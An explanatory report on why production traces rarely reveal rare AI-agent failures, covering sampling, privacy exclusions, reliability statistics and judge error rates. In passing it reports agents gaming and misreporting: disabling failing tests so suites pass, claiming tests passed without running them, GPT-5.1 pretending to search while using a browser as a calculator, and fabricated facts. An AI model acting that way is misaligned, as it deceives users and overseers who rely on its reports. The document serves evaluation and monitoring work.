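# Sparse production traces and the limits of testing AI agents before deployment

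## Agent traces and what testers use them for

An AI agent is a computer system in which a language model, a program trained to produce text in reply to text, works towards a goal by taking actions as well as writing answers. The OECD's *Can we create a clear understanding of what agentic AI is* describes agents as systems that perceive and act on their environment with some autonomy, using tools as needed. A tool is a function in other software that the model can call, for example to search a database, send an email, run code or move money. Companies now use agents to answer customers, write software and do office work.

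Before a company releases an agent, or a new version of one, its engineers try to find out how it will behave with real users. Records of earlier real use are among the best materials for this testing, but they contain few examples, and often none, of the rare failures and unusual situations that could do the most harm. Some of these events hardly ever happened, while others happened but were later lost from the record, or nobody recognised them.

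A trace is the recorded sequence of messages, tool calls, tool results and outputs from one run of an agent. Anthropic's guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* mostly calls this a "transcript". *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (Huo, Pan and Roychoudhury, 2026) calls it a "trajectory" and counts the agent's internal reasoning as part of each step. A production log consists of the traces from an agent's real use that remain after any sampling, filtering and deletion.

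### One run of a refund agent

Suppose a shop runs an agent that handles refunds. A customer writes that a $60 kettle arrived broken and asks for the money back. The agent calls the order system, which returns the purchase: delivered nine days ago, with $40 paid by card and $20 by gift voucher. It calls the policy database, which returns a rule that refunds within 30 days go back to the original means of payment. It calls the payment tool to send $60 to the card, and the tool replies that it has accepted the payment. The agent's fourth call sends a confirmation email. Then the agent tells the customer the refund is on its way.

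The agent has broken the shop's rule, because $20 should have gone back to the voucher, even though the customer is content and the closing message is true. No one could detect this from the request and the final answer alone. The error shows up in the middle of the trace, where the result of the first call doesn't match the arguments of the third.

In a test of a single prompt and answer, the tester supplies a question and grades the reply, with no intermediate steps to examine. An agent can go wrong at any step, and the error carries into later steps. Huo and colleagues describe a misunderstanding in the first step that goes undetected until the agent falls into an endless loop. They also note that agents often take more than 40 steps when fixing reported software problems. The same request can also produce different sequences of calls, because the output of language models varies from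 run to run.

Advice differs on how closely testers should inspect the route an agent takes. Anthropic advises against requiring particular tool calls in a particular order, since agents regularly find valid routes that the test's designers did not anticipate. Min, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *TraceDance*, stress the danger of inspecting too little, because an agent can complete a coding task while leaking an access token into a log, or disable a failing test so that the whole suite passes. A tester can address both concerns by requiring a few steps and forbidding others while leaving the rest of the route open. Anthropic's own sample test for a refund agent, for example, requires an identity check and caps the refund at $100.

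A trace isn't a complete account of what happened, either. Anthropic distinguishes the transcript from the outcome, which is the final state of the world outside the conversation. An agent may say it has booked a flight, but it has succeeded only if the airline's database holds a reservation. *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 90 studies and found that logging systems commonly keep inputs, outputs and timings, but less often keep the agent's reasoning or the permissions under which it acted. The shop's log could contain all four calls in full without showing whether the agent had authority to pay out $60.

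### Failures, failure modes and the long tail

The misdirected $20 is a failure, a single occasion on which an agent went wrong. A failure mode is a distinct way of going wrong, in this case "sends the whole refund to one payment method when the customer used two". If the agent makes the same mistake next week with a lamp, that is a second failure with the same failure mode. Paying twice because the payment tool was slow to reply would be a different failure mode.

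Testers need judgement to decide what counts as a failure and which failures belong together. Anthropic reports that its model Claude Opus 4.5 failed a flight-booking test, as written, by finding a loophole in the airline's policy that gave the customer a better result. To group failures, Min and colleagues set aside 20,000 sessions from two deployed agent systems. One language model picked out suspect behaviour and another grouped equivalent findings. The researchers then chose by hand the groups that recurred and that software could locate in a trace. Their evaluation used the resulting 28 families, which included repeating a failed action unchanged and claiming that tests had passed without running them. Because they selected for recurrence, they were unlikely to include a failure mode that appeared only once in the 20,000 sessions.

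Many failure modes occur in the long tail, meaning situations that are each rare but together make up a real share of use. Most refund requests are similar, but some involve a customer who received the item as a gift, an order split across two currencies, a return window that closes at midnight in a different time zone, or a payment tool that times out after it has already paid. The shop may see each of these only a few times a year but see some unusual case every day.

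No team can list every situation an agent could face. *VITAL* (2026), a framework for validating agents in drug development, explains that user inputs, tool states, paths through the task and environmental conditions all vary at once, so their possible combinations are open-ended. An agent that performs well on routine cases may not perform well on others. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) gives the example of a payment agent that completes a standard transfer without trouble but needs to stop and seek approval when the amount exceeds its authority. Even a thousand traces of standard transfers don't show whether it would stop.

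### Three jobs for real traces

Testers can turn real traces into test cases. Anthropic suggests that a team starting out needs only 20 to 50 simple tasks drawn from real failures, and that teams whose agents are already in use look in their bug tracker and support queue. TraceDance, a system built by Min and colleagues, creates test cases from traces at a much larger scale. It searches recorded sessions for a behaviour that a developer describes in plain language, cuts each matching trace just before the agent misbehaved, and has a different model take the next turn. A panel of three language models then grades that turn. Because the recorded session doesn't have to be rerun, the method works even for traces that involved private tools. It produced 4,125 test cases from 252,557 sessions, and nine leading models passed 26.7% of the time on average.

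TraceDance selects moments at which some agent had already gone wrong, so that pass rate describes behaviour at known trouble spots, not how often the nine models would misbehave in ordinary use. To estimate that, a tester also needs traces that show how common each situation is. A shop that knows how many of its refund requests involve split payments can tell whether the voucher mistake is rare or costs it money every week. Only a representative log can show this, so collecting more interesting failures wouldn't help. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) therefore excluded several kinds of traffic from ChatGPT conversations and sampled uniformly from the remaining user turns, rather than picking out the difficult ones.

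Traces can also reveal failures that nobody had imagined. Williams and colleagues at OpenAI describe one they call "calculator hacking", in which the model GPT-5.1 used its web browser tool as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched. A tester listing possible misbehaviour would be unlikely to think of that. In *Screen Before You Serve*, a study of customer-service agents at the bank Nubank, Alcobaça, Rossell and colleagues (2026) point out that hand-written tests exercise the scenarios someone thought to write down, and may miss tool states that real customers run into.

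A shortage of traces affects this last job most. Engineers can write test cases by hand, and 20 to 50 is a manageable number. TraceDance by default turns down a request if it can't assemble at least five cases, so the developer at least learns that material is short. A small log, if it is representative, will still show roughly which situations are common, although it will be a poor guide to the rare ones. But engineers can't write a substitute for a trace of something they haven't thought of, and they won't notice that it is missing. If they have never considered split payments, a test suite with no case for split payments will look as complete to them as one that has it.

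The evidence that logs can be used this way is encouraging but thin. Williams and colleagues found that an automated audit of GPT-5.1's replies to recorded conversations would have exposed calculator hacking before release. They also point out that this is a single, relatively common behaviour. We can infer little from this result about the chances of finding a behaviour a thousand times rarer.

### With and without a predecessor

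Before its first release, an agent has had no users, so testers have no traces of its use. In *Agent Seer*, Karumuri, Vemula and Lopes Pegna (2026), writing from Apple, use the term "cold-start evaluation problem" for the difficulty of producing realistic test data for a set of tools that has none. Testers may be able to borrow usage logs from elsewhere if the agent uses well-known public tools, but no such logs exist for new, private or fast-changing tools. Karumuri and colleagues add that even existing logs may not cover niche or difficult cases. To address the problem, they have a language model invent scenarios from the tools' written specifications.

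A team could instead release early to a few users and wait for real traces, but then customers suffer any failure before the team learns of it. The traces are also a skewed sample. According to *Cold-Start Evaluation*, a practitioner's essay on tianpan.co, early adopters find clever uses and forgive rough edges, while people who hit a problem on their first try and never came back are underrepresented.

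The team testing a new version is better off, because it can use traces from the version already in service. Williams and colleagues used a method called deployment simulation, in which they gave candidate models (the unreleased versions under test) the opening parts of users' conversations with an earlier model and examined what the candidate models wrote next. Alcobaça and colleagues used 4,000 real conversations with Nubank's Card Delivery agent to set up simulated customers, and held back another 4,000 to check the simulation against.

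Nubank then applied the same workflow to a successor, Card Management, which handles a broader range of requests about customers' cards. The older agent's conversations about deliveries are good evidence on deliveries, but they can contain little about how to carry out tasks that agent couldn't perform. For the added functions, the team is close to the position of a first release again, even though it has many logged conversations. Williams and colleagues make a similar reservation about their own method, noting that old conversations may not reveal the risks that come with new abilities. Distinguishing between parts of an agent's work is therefore often more useful than distinguishing between whole agents.

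### Sparse logs and sparse-looking logs

A tester who finds few examples of a failure in a log may have a sparse log, meaning one in which the event was rare or absent during the period recorded. Williams and colleagues give the example of a catastrophic failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations, which is unlikely to appear when testers simulate a million. It is just as unlikely to appear in a log of a million real conversations, even if the log is complete and perfectly labelled.

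In this report, a "sparse-looking" log is one that has few visible examples because recording, sampling, deletion or labelling lost the rest. The term is not standard in the field. Williams and colleagues, for example, excluded some traffic from their ChatGPT sample, including all conversations with file attachments, which their processing system could not handle. If the model regularly misread attached spreadsheets, users would encounter the failure every day, but the sample would contain no examples of it. The researchers note more generally that their estimates best represent the traffic that remained after filtering.

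A sparse log and a sparse-looking log need different remedies. When a log is sparse because an event didn't occur, better logging can't produce examples of it, so testers need other sources of evidence, such as simulated users, deliberately constructed situations or reasoning about the system's design. When a log only looks sparse, the events did occur, and the remedy is to record or detect them. Detecting them can be harder than recording them. *When Errors Become Narratives* (2026) examines 22 documented incidents in one continuously running agent system. In four of them, language models turned error messages, stale alerts and similar material into confident false reports for the user. A person or program skimming those traces for signs of a crash could have missed the failures because the reports were written in fluent prose.

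A team that mistakes a sparse-looking log for a truly sparse one will conclude that a frequent failure is rare and give it low priority. A team that blames its logging for a truly sparse log can spend months improving the records and see nothing new. Teams often can't tell which kind of log they have from the log alone, but they can sometimes find out by checking an independent record. For example, if the refund agent's log shows no double payments, the shop can compare it with the bank statement.

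## How many runs it takes to see a rare failure

A team can use elementary probability to calculate how long a log, or how large a set of tests, must be before a rare failure is likely to appear in it.

Suppose the shop's refund agent fails in a fraction p of its sessions, and that the sessions are independent, so a failure in one doesn't change the chance of a failure in the next. Each session then succeeds with probability 1 − p, so n sessions in a row all succeed with probability (1 − p)^n. If the agent fails in 1% of sessions, a tester who runs 100 of them still has a 37% chance of seeing no failures.

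### The rule of three

Testers usually have n runs without a failure and want to know how high the failure rate could still be. The usual approach is to find the failure rate p that would give n clean runs only a 5% chance of happening, by solving (1 − p)^n = 0.05. Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3, and because ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p for small p, p is about 3/n. Statisticians call this 95% upper bound on the failure rate the rule of three.

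After 500 runs with no failures, the 95% upper confidence bound on the failure rate is 0.6%. At a shop that handles 50,000 sessions a day, that rate would mean 300 failures a day, though the true rate may be far lower, or even zero. A single failure among the 500 runs would raise the bound to about 0.95%.

By the same equation, a team needs about 3/p runs to have a 95% chance of seeing a given failure at least once. That is about 30,000 runs for a failure that occurs once in 10,000 sessions.

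| Failure rate | Chance that 500 runs show it | Runs for a 95% chance of seeing it once | Failures a day in 50,000 sessions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 99% | 300 | 500 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 39% | 3,000 | 50 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 5% | 30,000 | 5 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.05% | 3,000,000 | 1 every 20 days |

A 500-run test would therefore have a 95% chance of missing a failure that hits five customers a day. To bring the upper bound down to one failure a day, the shop would need 150,000 runs without a failure, which is three days' worth of traffic. A service of any size would need three days' worth of traffic to reach that bound, so a busier service needs a bigger test.

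Large AI companies are a long way from that ratio. *Forecasting rare language model behaviors*, from Anthropic, contrasts evaluations run on thousands of examples with a deployed model that might process billions of queries a day. In *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026) conclude that behaviour nobody saw during development is likely to become prominent in use. They add that a tester who only samples outputs and counts will almost certainly estimate the probability of a sufficiently rare event as zero. Both papers propose methods that need fewer runs than counting.

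The rule of three also covers only the mix of sessions that the team tested. If the 500 runs came from a hand-written suite with no split payments, the 0.6% bound does not apply to split payments. The rule also assumes that the judge, the person or program that labels each trace, catches every failure. If the judge catches only half of them, the true failure rate could be as high as 1.2% even when all 500 runs are labeled clean.

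### Why one sighting is rarely enough

A failure that appears once in a large sample is easy to overlook. A reviewer who notices it may not be able to tell whether it is a new failure mode, a freak result or a labelling mistake.

Williams and colleagues had to allow for this when they studied GPT-5.4. Before looking at how the model behaved in real use, they registered a prediction that its ChatGPT traffic would contain no new type of misaligned behaviour above a certain rate. They chose the lowest rate at which their audit of that traffic should reliably detect a new type.

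Their sample contained about 700,000 conversations from two weeks in March 2026. They assumed the audit would always find a new type that occurred at least 10 times in the sample, and they gave it no credit for finding anything rarer. They also assumed there were at most 10 new types to find, and accepted a 5% chance of missing one or more of them. The chance of at least one miss can't exceed the sum of the chances of missing each type, so they divided the 5% by 10 and allowed each type a 0.5% chance of being missed.

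The threshold is the rate at which a type has only a 0.5% chance of appearing fewer than 10 times in 700,000 conversations. That rate is 0.00286%, or about one conversation in 35,000, which gives 20 expected occurrences. The expected number has to be well above 10 because counts vary by chance, and a type that averaged 10 occurrences would appear fewer than 10 times in 46% of samples.

The rule of three requires only three expected occurrences for a 95% chance of seeing a failure at least once. Seeing a single type of failure at least 10 times, with the same 5% risk of falling short, requires nearly 16, and doing so for 10 types at once requires 20 of each. Under the same assumptions, a smaller team with 10,000 traces would have a threshold of 0.2%, the rate that gives 20 expected occurrences. At the shop's volume, a new failure mode could occur almost 100 times a day and still be below that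 threshold.

The audit of GPT-5.4's traffic found no new type. How reassuring this is depends on the assumption that the audit never misses a type with 10 occurrences, and the evidence for that is slim. An earlier audit would have caught calculator hacking, but that behaviour was fairly common, occurring about 35 times per 100,000 turns in GPT-5.4's traffic, some 12 times the threshold. If the audit needed 30 occurrences to detect a type, the threshold would rise to about 0.0066%. Even the original threshold would correspond to more than 28,000 occurrences a day in a service with a billion daily conversations.

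### Sessions that resemble each other

These calculations assume that sessions are independent, but logged sessions seldom are. One customer of the refund agent may always pay with the same combination of card and voucher, or phrase every request in the same confusing way. If the agent mishandles one of that customer's sessions, it will probably mishandle the others, so the customer's fiftieth session adds much less information than a new customer's first.

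Survey statisticians measure the loss with the design effect, 1 + (m − 1)r, where m is the number of sessions from each customer and r is the correlation between two sessions from the same customer. The correlation is 0 if those sessions are no more alike than sessions from different customers, and 1 if they always turn out the same way. Dividing the number of sessions by the design effect gives the number of independent sessions that would be equally informative.

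Suppose a log has 10,000 sessions from 200 customers, 50 from each, with a correlation of 0.2 between sessions from the same customer. The design effect is 1 + 49 × 0.2 = 10.8, so the log gives about as much information as 930 independent sessions. If none of the 10,000 sessions failed, the rule of three applied to the raw count would give an upper bound of 0.03% on the failure rate, or 15 failures a day at the shop. Applied to 930, it gives an upper bound of about 0.32%, or about 160 failures a day.

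That correction is approximate, because the design effect describes the uncertainty in an estimated average and applies less well when there are no failures. The team also can't estimate r from a log with no failures, because it can't see whether failures cluster by customer. It has to use a value from a more common failure that it thinks behaves similarly.

In the extreme case where a failure depends entirely on the customer, we can calculate the chance of missing it without estimating r. Suppose one customer in 200 has an account type that the agent always mishandles. A log of 200 customers has a 37% chance of including no such customer, however many sessions each contributes. With 10,000 customers, that chance would be practically zero.

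Runs can resemble each other even when they don't come from the same customer. A team that runs 50 test cases 100 times each has 5,000 runs but only 50 situations. Sessions from the same week can also share causes. Williams and colleagues found that rates of misbehaviour often varied more from week to week under a single model than from one model to the next, although updates to the models' standing instructions may account for some of this.

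### When every run is a long task

Many companies can test an agent on thirty thousand refund conversations, but that many runs can be impractical for agents that do long tasks. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, written for the evaluation organisation METR, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) say that public models' abilities relevant to AI research are growing quickly and becoming harder to measure. To find these models' limits, testers have to set longer and harder tasks. An agent may finish such a task much faster than a person, but it still uses a lot of computing, and somebody has to check the result.

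The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports that METR let AI models spend up to $10,000 per run on speeding up the training of a small language model. At $10,000 each, 500 runs would cost $5 million and 30,000 would cost $300 million. Long tasks are also expensive to prepare. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* estimates that having two people attempt each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would cost more than a million dollars. If an agent then completed all 50 without a failure, the upper bound on its failure rate would still be about 6%.

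Long runs contain more to examine. If an agent makes 300 tool calls per run and each has a 1-in-10,000 chance of going wrong, about 3% of runs will contain an error, and 100 runs would give a 95% chance of seeing one. This assumes the calls are independent, but calls within a run share a task, a set of files and any earlier mistake. With a correlation of 0.2 between calls in the same run, the design effect is about 61, so the 30,000 calls in those 100 runs provide only as much information as roughly 490 independent calls.

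### The argument that testing can't show very low failure rates

Engineers of aircraft and nuclear plants encountered this problem decades ago. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, NASA, 1993) considers flight software that must have no more than a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a 10-hour flight. Software that just meets this limit would run for about 10 billion hours, on average, before failing. Testing one copy would take more than a million years, on average, to produce a single failure, and testing 10,000 copies at once would still take 114 years.

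The calculation assumes that every input is equally likely to cause a failure. It also treats the software as a black box, so testers learn only whether it failed. Butler and Finelli point out that testing would be harder if the probability of failure changed, because testers would have to estimate it separately for each stage of the flight.

One approach was to fix bugs as they appear, plot how quickly the failure rate falls, and extrapolate. In published data on one program, the trend implied that engineers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target. Finding the last of these would take about 340,000 years.

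The other was to have separate teams write several versions of the program and use the majority output. If two versions each fail once in 100,000 hours, independently of each other, both should fail together only about once in 10 billion hours. But in an experiment by Knight and Leveson, with 27 versions of a program and a million inputs, versions failed on the same inputs much more often than independence would predict. Butler and Finelli add that a century of testing could easily miss joint failures even if they were a thousand times more frequent than calculated. A team that has a second language model check the first faces the same difficulty if it multiplies their error rates to estimate how often both will fail.

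Butler and Finelli allow an exception for systems that receive inputs rarely but can be tested quickly. If a system handles one input a day and a test takes a tenth of a second, the million years of testing shrink to 1.3 years. They set such systems aside because flight software doesn't work this way. Many agents are closer to the exception, since a company can run thousands of test sessions in parallel without waiting for customers. Few agents need a failure rate as low as one in a billion, either. A target of one in 10,000 requires 30,000 realistic runs, and the obstacle is their cost.

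Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reached a similar conclusion by asking what an observer should believe after a period without failures. They assumed a constant failure rate, testing that resembles real use, and an observer with no prior opinion about the rate. After t hours without a failure, the observer should give even odds that the system will run for another t hours without one. By the same reasoning, 500 clean runs of the refund agent would justify even odds that the next 500 will also be clean. The shop gets through 500 runs in under 15 minutes, so the chance of a clean first day would be about 1%.

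Those odds depend heavily on the assumption that a team knows nothing about its system before testing, which is rarely true. The main reply to the 1993 papers is that testing is only part of the evidence. Engineers also know how they built the system, how similar systems have performed and, sometimes, what they have proved about its design. Littlewood and Strigini accept this but expect such evidence to add only modest confidence. If a development method has produced 10 successful systems out of 10, an observer who began with no opinion should give the eleventh only an 11 in 12 chance of success. They also calculate that if someone wants to conclude that a system will typically run for a million hours without failing, but tests it for only a thousand, they must more or less believe that conclusion before the test begins.

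Safety standards already use testing as one kind of evidence among several. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the industrial standard IEC 61508 highly recommends statistical testing at its most demanding safety level, but states that the technique can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability. Engineers can also design the surrounding system so that nobody has to rely on a tiny failure rate. Littlewood and Strigini cite British nuclear guidance under which engineers could never assume that safety software fails less than once in 10,000 demands, and so had to add separate protection. The shop could do something similar by having its payment system refuse any refund the agent requests that is larger than the original purchase.

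In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), Littlewood and Strigini stood by the basic conclusion of their earlier work but denied ever having set a fixed numerical limit on what testing can show. They wrote that cheaper computing had made much longer tests feasible, and that the doubts were now about the test equipment and how to decide whether an output was correct. A million clean runs of the refund agent against a simulated payment tool that never times out would leave the double-payment failure untested.

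## How failures that happened go missing from the log

The shop's refund agent sent $20 of voucher money to a customer's card. A tester will learn of this from the production log only if the recording software captured the session, the shop was allowed to keep it, the sampling rule selected it, nobody deleted it, and whoever read it noticed that something was wrong.

### Sessions that testers can't see

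Some sessions never reach storage. If the agent's process crashes after paying the customer but before writing its record, the shop has no trace of a payment that the bank shows. Crashes and timeouts tend to happen when other things are going wrong, so this kind of loss probably removes more failed sessions than ordinary ones.

Privacy rules and contracts remove far more. The 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations that Williams and colleagues analysed came only from users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. Besides the conversations with attachments, the researchers left out Temporary Chats (which stay out of the user's history), employees' own use, and ChatGPT Enterprise. They also left out Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and all traffic through the API, which other companies' software uses to call the models.

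Much agent work is in the excluded part, including refund agents that shops build on OpenAI models through the API and long tasks that programmers hand over to Codex. The researchers separately studied about 120,000 Codex sessions from OpenAI's own employees, but they could use only sessions for which they had the full state of the code, and an AI company's staff are not typical programmers.

Anthropic's published studies have a similar gap. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain et al., 2024) describes a system that has language models summarise conversations, group similar summaries and describe each group, so that analysts see the descriptions and not the conversations. The published results leave out business customers and customers with "zero retention" agreements. In 2026, Anthropic used the system, now called Anthropic Insights, to run studies for three outside research groups. According to Anthropic's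 *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026), those studies again used no data from Team, Enterprise or API customers.

Clio also leaves out rare events in the traffic it does cover. It discards any group with fewer than a minimum number of conversations or accounts, because describing a very small group could identify someone. *CLIOPATRA* (2026), a study of how an attacker might extract private information from Clio, gives a group of fewer than 50 chats as an example of what Clio would remove. The system in *Differentially Private Semantic Plans for Aggregate Insight Generation* (2026) adds random noise to each group's size and releases nothing about a group whose noisy count is below 50. Its test runs used 2,000 records, so a pattern was unlikely to appear in the results unless it made up about 2.5% of them.

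With a minimum of 50, a failure that occurs once in 20,000 conversations would just reach the threshold in a run of a million if all 50 cases landed in one group, but they probably wouldn't. If the analyst groups conversations by the user's task, the voucher mistake will be scattered among the groups for kettles, lamps and shoes. Tamkin and colleagues say that Clio isn't useful for finding rare patterns, however serious, and can't prove that a behaviour is absent.

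Anthropic also plans to raise the minimum group sizes substantially in future studies, after outside testers linked one published group to a popular open-source project. The testers did not identify any users. For safety investigations, Tamkin and colleagues turn these minimums off and let a few authorised staff trace results back to accounts. Researchers can therefore see much less than the safety team does in the same stored conversations.

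### Sampling at the start or at the end

A busy service may keep only some of its traces to save money. *Sampling*, a documentation page from the open-source trace collection project OpenTelemetry, describes two ways of choosing which to keep.

In head sampling, the software decides whether to keep a trace as early as possible, without examining the whole trace. It usually applies a fixed rule to the trace's identification number to keep a set share, such as 5%. The misdirected refund then has a 5% chance of being kept, like every other session. This leaves fewer examples of each behaviour but keeps their proportions roughly the same. OpenTelemetry says that for high-volume systems, a sample of 1% or less often represents the rest very accurately. That is true of common behaviour, but a 1% sample of a million sessions will contain, on average, half an example of a failure that occurs once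 in 20,000 sessions.

In tail sampling, the software waits until it has all or most of a trace before applying rules to it. It can keep every trace that contains an error, is slow, or has some chosen attribute. If the payment tool times out and the agent pays twice, a rule about errors or slowness should catch it. Neither rule would catch the voucher mistake, because all four tool calls returned normally and at normal speed. Its trace would be kept at whatever rate the shop sets for ordinary traces, such as the earlier 5%.

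The shop could add a rule to keep the trace of every order paid for with two methods, but someone would first have to suspect that split payments were causing failures.

Tail sampling also distorts the log. Suppose 2% of a million sessions contain an error, and a company keeps all of those and 5% of the rest. It will store 20,000 traces with errors and 49,000 without, so errors will make up 29% of the log. To estimate how common something is, an analyst has to count each trace without an error 20 times. Some companies apply head sampling first to protect the system from overload, and the tail rules can then select only from the traces that head sampling kept.

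Many agent teams don't need to sample. MLflow's *Sampling Strategies for Distributed Systems Observability* recommends combining head and tail sampling for most production software but advises against sampling calls to language models and agents. OpenTelemetry suggests that teams consider sampling if they produce about 1,000 or more traces a second, and avoid it if they produce a few tens of small traces a second or fewer. The shop's 50,000 sessions a day average less than one a second. Agent traces aren't small, but at that volume the shop can probably keep them all.

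### Deleted traces and incomplete ones

Saving all traces helps only until the shop deletes them. Suppose the shop deletes traces after 30 days, and a failure occurs in one session in a million, or once every 20 days. The log will hold 1.5 examples on average, and 22% of the time it will hold none. A log from July will also contain no post-Christmas gift returns. And if a customer takes six weeks to notice that a voucher wasn't credited, the shop will have deleted the trace before the complaint arrives.

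A saved trace can also lack the details that would show the failure. If the shop saves space by storing the arguments of each tool call but not the result, the refund trace will show $60 going to a card but not the $20 voucher. If it stores both but later changes its refund policy, a reviewer who checks the trace against the current policy may find nothing wrong. Williams and colleagues face this problem on a larger scale in coding work, where a typical session can involve hundreds of tool calls that read or change things outside the conversation.

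Sometimes the missing detail is the model's reasoning. Williams and colleagues track "fabricated facts", in which the model presents something as true although its own reasoning indicates that it isn't. This was the most common of their 20 categories in GPT-5.4's traffic, at 322 per 100,000 replies. A judge reading a log without the reasoning might still notice that a statement is false, but it couldn't tell a fabrication from an honest mistake.

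Message labels can also mislead reviewers, because agent software often sends the model automatic reminders and scheduled prompts in the same format as messages from the user. People wrote only 31% of the user-side messages in the traces that Min and colleagues collected from OpenClaw, an agent system for personal and office tasks. A reviewer who mistakes a scheduled prompt for a customer's request will misjudge what the agent did next.

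### Failures that raise no error

The voucher mistake is a silent failure. *Insights Generator* (Manglik, Kalmath et al., 2026) uses the term for behaviour that makes an agent less reliable without triggering an explicit error signal. Its example comes from runs in which a model could write Python code to help answer expert-level academic questions. Of 112 runs that used Python and ended in a wrong answer, 94 contained code that ran without errors but calculated the wrong thing. The model cross-checked its work in 19 runs but never found the mistake, because it checked the calculation for consistency without questioning the approach behind it.

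Calculator hacking is silent in the same way, because the browser call succeeds and the sum may be right. A monitoring system that checks for errors, delays or complaints won't detect it.

Even a frequent problem can go unrecognised for weeks. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three infrastructure bugs that made its Claude models' answers worse in August and September 2025. The first bug began on August 5 and sent about 0.8% of Claude Sonnet 4 requests to the wrong type of server. Anthropic opened an investigation only in late August. After a routine change made the problem worse, the share peaked at 16% in one hour on August 31. Anthropic deployed a fix on September 4. About 30% of the people who used Claude Code, its coding agent, during this period had at least one message sent to the wrong type of server.

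Users complained early, but Anthropic couldn't distinguish their reports from the usual complaints. Its evaluations didn't show the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Internal privacy controls also limited engineers' access to conversations, especially those that users hadn't submitted as feedback, so the engineers couldn't easily examine the examples they needed. Anthropic says the controls protect users but acknowledges that they made the bugs harder to identify and reproduce.

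One of the other bugs depended on how the system batched requests, so the same prompt could work once and fail the next time. No one can see the batching by reading a conversation. InfoQ (2026) reports that Anthropic later missed three more problems with Claude Code, both in its internal evaluations and in its staff's own use of the product.

### Multiplying the losses

The losses compound with each step. Suppose an agent handles a million sessions and fails in one of every 20,000. Suppose also that each step removes failed and ordinary sessions at the same rate, and that a judge then reads the sessions that remain.

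| Step | Share of failures that survives | Failures left |
|---|---|---|
| All sessions | 100% | 50 |
| Eligible for analysis | 70% | 35 |
| Sampled | 5% | 1.75 |
| Recognised as failures | 60% | 1.05 |

The tester would see about 1.05 failures out of 50 on average. Counts of rare, independent events follow the Poisson distribution, so the chance of seeing none is e^(−1.05), or 35%.

In this example, sampling causes most of the loss. If the team kept every eligible trace, it would expect to recognise 21 failures. At the current sampling rate, perfect recognition alone would raise the expected number only to 1.75, and access to all the excluded traffic alone would raise it only to 1.5.

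But sampling is also the easiest loss to correct for. The team knows it kept 35,000 traces, so if it finds no failures, it can apply the rule of three to that number rather than to a million. Dividing the result by the 60% recognition rate gives an upper bound of about 0.014% on the failure rate, or 143 failures per million sessions, which is consistent with the true rate of 50 per million.

No such correction works for exclusions, because the bound covers only eligible traffic. Suppose the failure usually involves an attached invoice and the team excludes sessions with attachments, leaving only 10% of the failures eligible. The expected number of visible failures falls to 0.15, and the chance of seeing none rises to 86%. To correct for this, the team would need to know where the failures occur, which it can't learn from the traffic it kept.

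### When most flags are wrong

Under recognition, the table covers only missed failures, but judges also flag sessions in which nothing went wrong. When failures are rare, these false alarms can far outnumber the real ones.

Suppose one session in 10,000 is a failure, and the judge flags 80% of failures (its recall) and 0.1% of sound sessions (its false alarm rate). In a million sessions, it flags 80 of the 100 failures and about 1,000 of the 999,900 sound sessions. About 7% of its flags are correct, so an engineer who reads 20 of them has roughly a one-in-five chance of finding no real failure.

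If the team knows both error rates, it can correct for them. Let p be the true failure rate, R the recall and F the false alarm rate. The share of sessions the judge flags, q, is the sum of correct flags and false alarms:

q = pR + (1 − p)F

Solving for p gives:

p = (q − F) / (R − F)

Here q is about 0.108%, so p is (0.00108 − 0.001) / (0.8 − 0.001), or one in 10,000, as it should be.

The formula becomes unreliable when F is close to q, as it is here, because the answer then depends on the small difference between them. If the false alarm rate is 0.1% but the team believes it is 0.11%, it will calculate a negative failure rate. Measuring F precisely enough takes a lot of work. A team that tests its judge on 10,000 traces known to be sound should expect 10 false alarms, give or take about three. That leaves an uncertainty of about 0.03 percentage points, three times the failure rate the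 team wants to estimate.

Recall is hard to measure for the opposite reason, because it requires a set of known failures. A judge that catches 8 out of 10 could have a true recall from about 44% to 97%. Those 10 failures are also likely to be the obvious ones, since somebody has already found them. The formula fails if R and F are equal, because the judge's flags then carry no information. It also gives misleading results if the judge's error rates on the log differ from those the team measured.

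Having people check the flags is usually better. In the example, they would read 1,080 traces and find 80 real failures, which removes F from the calculation. The team would still need the recall to estimate how many failures the judge missed. Comparing two detectors can reveal some missed failures, but not those that both overlook. Tamkin and colleagues compared Anthropic's safety classifiers with a language model's ratings of how concerning conversations were, then examined groups where the two disagreed. They found that the classifiers often missed translations of sexually explicit text.

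The wording of the judge's question also affects the false alarm rate. Anthropic warns researchers that if they ask Claude to name a problem in every conversation, it will name one, however minor, and the results will overstate how often things go wrong. The company recommends giving Claude an explicit "nothing notable" option.

Published figures on a judge's agreement with people don't show how well it would work on a log where failures are rare, because researchers often measure agreement where failures are common. Min and colleagues compared their three-model panel with human annotators on 84 test cases, and the two agreed on whether a response passed 81% of the time. The annotators marked 83% of the responses as failures, so a judge that failed every response would have agreed with them more often. The reported figures imply that the panel failed about 85% of the responses that people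 failed, but also 39% of the few that people passed. Those false alarms hardly matter when most responses are bad, but with the same error rates in a log with one failure per 10,000 sessions, only about one flag in 4,600 would be correct. Min and colleagues designed the panel to grade responses, and they use a different procedure to search their logs.

### Searching a quarter of a million sessions

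Having a language model read every trace is expensive. The 252,557 sessions that Min and colleagues collected contain roughly 12 billion tokens (the word fragments that language models process), and a developer with a new question would have to pay to have them all read again.

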